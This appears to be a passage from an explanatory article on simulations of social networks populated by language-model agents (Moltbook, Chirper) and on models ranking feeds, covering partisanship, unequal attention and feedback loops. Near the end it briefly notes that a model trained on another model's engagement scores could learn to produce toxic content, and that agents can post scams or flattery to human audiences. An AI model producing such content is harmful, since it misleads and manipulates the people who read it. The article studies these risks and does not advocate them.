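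This agrees with some evidence from real platforms. In Twitter's own data, parties at the extremes generally gained less from ranking than moderate parties, and Wang and colleagues found less extreme news sources in X's ranked feed. But a correlation of 0.11 accounts for only about 1 percent of the variation in follower numbers, and in one of the five runs the correlation was 0.01.

A more basic objection to the simulation is that when GPT-4o mini plays a conservative churchgoer, it may reproduce what people have written about such users instead of what they would do. Its training data included a great deal about partisan Americans and social media. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge that the models carry biases and that such simulations are hard to validate. They got similar results with Llama and DeepSeek models, but those models were presumably trained on much of the same text. *The Anatomy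 of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) similarly suggests that interaction on Moltbook may be only a "thin simulacrum" of human behavior.

The objection is weaker for inequality than for partisanship. A repost shows a post to more users, who can then repost it again and follow its author, so some inequality would arise even if users reposted at random. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found similarly uneven attention among about 185,000 Moltbook agents, although Moltbook's feeds also favor posts with high scores. The advantage of partisan users, however, depends on what the simulated users chose to repost and whom they chose to follow, and stereotypes from the training data could influence those choices.

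### When models rank what models write

On Moltbook, agents write the posts and cast the votes that rank them. Those votes hardly depended on content, so no style gained much of an advantage. A model told to rank a feed can be far more selective. In the audit by Pagan and colleagues, 41 percent of the posts from X were about news and social issues, but these made up about 77 percent of the posts the models chose under the neutral instruction. That share could grow without any human reactions. If agents wrote new posts in the proportions they saw in that feed, and a model ranked them with the same preference, the share in the next feed would be about 94 percent.

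This loop requires agents that adapt their writing to what they see. On Moltbook, Li and colleagues found that posts remained varied and did not gather into tighter clusters after the first few days. On Chirper, Hashemi and Macy found that agents connected by a follow became much more alike over a longer period, a year. The two networks used different software and models, so the longer period may not be the only reason for the difference.

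Training could complete the feedback loop much faster. If a developer trained a model on another model's engagement scores for its drafts, the writing model would learn to produce what the scoring model rates as popular, including toxicity, though models judged popularity poorly in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The ranking audit is the most directly relevant of these studies to human audiences, because people wrote the posts and similar models now arrange feeds that people read. It measured what the models selected, not how readers responded. The likes on Chirper and Moltbook came from agents, so they are not evidence that people reward toxicity or ignore it. The agents' posts are more relevant, since the same models can post scams or flattery on a human platform without any engagement training. Larooij and Törnberg's result is best treated as a hypothesis about people. A platform could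 test it by removing popular strangers' posts from some users' feeds and recording whether those users then followed more extreme accounts.
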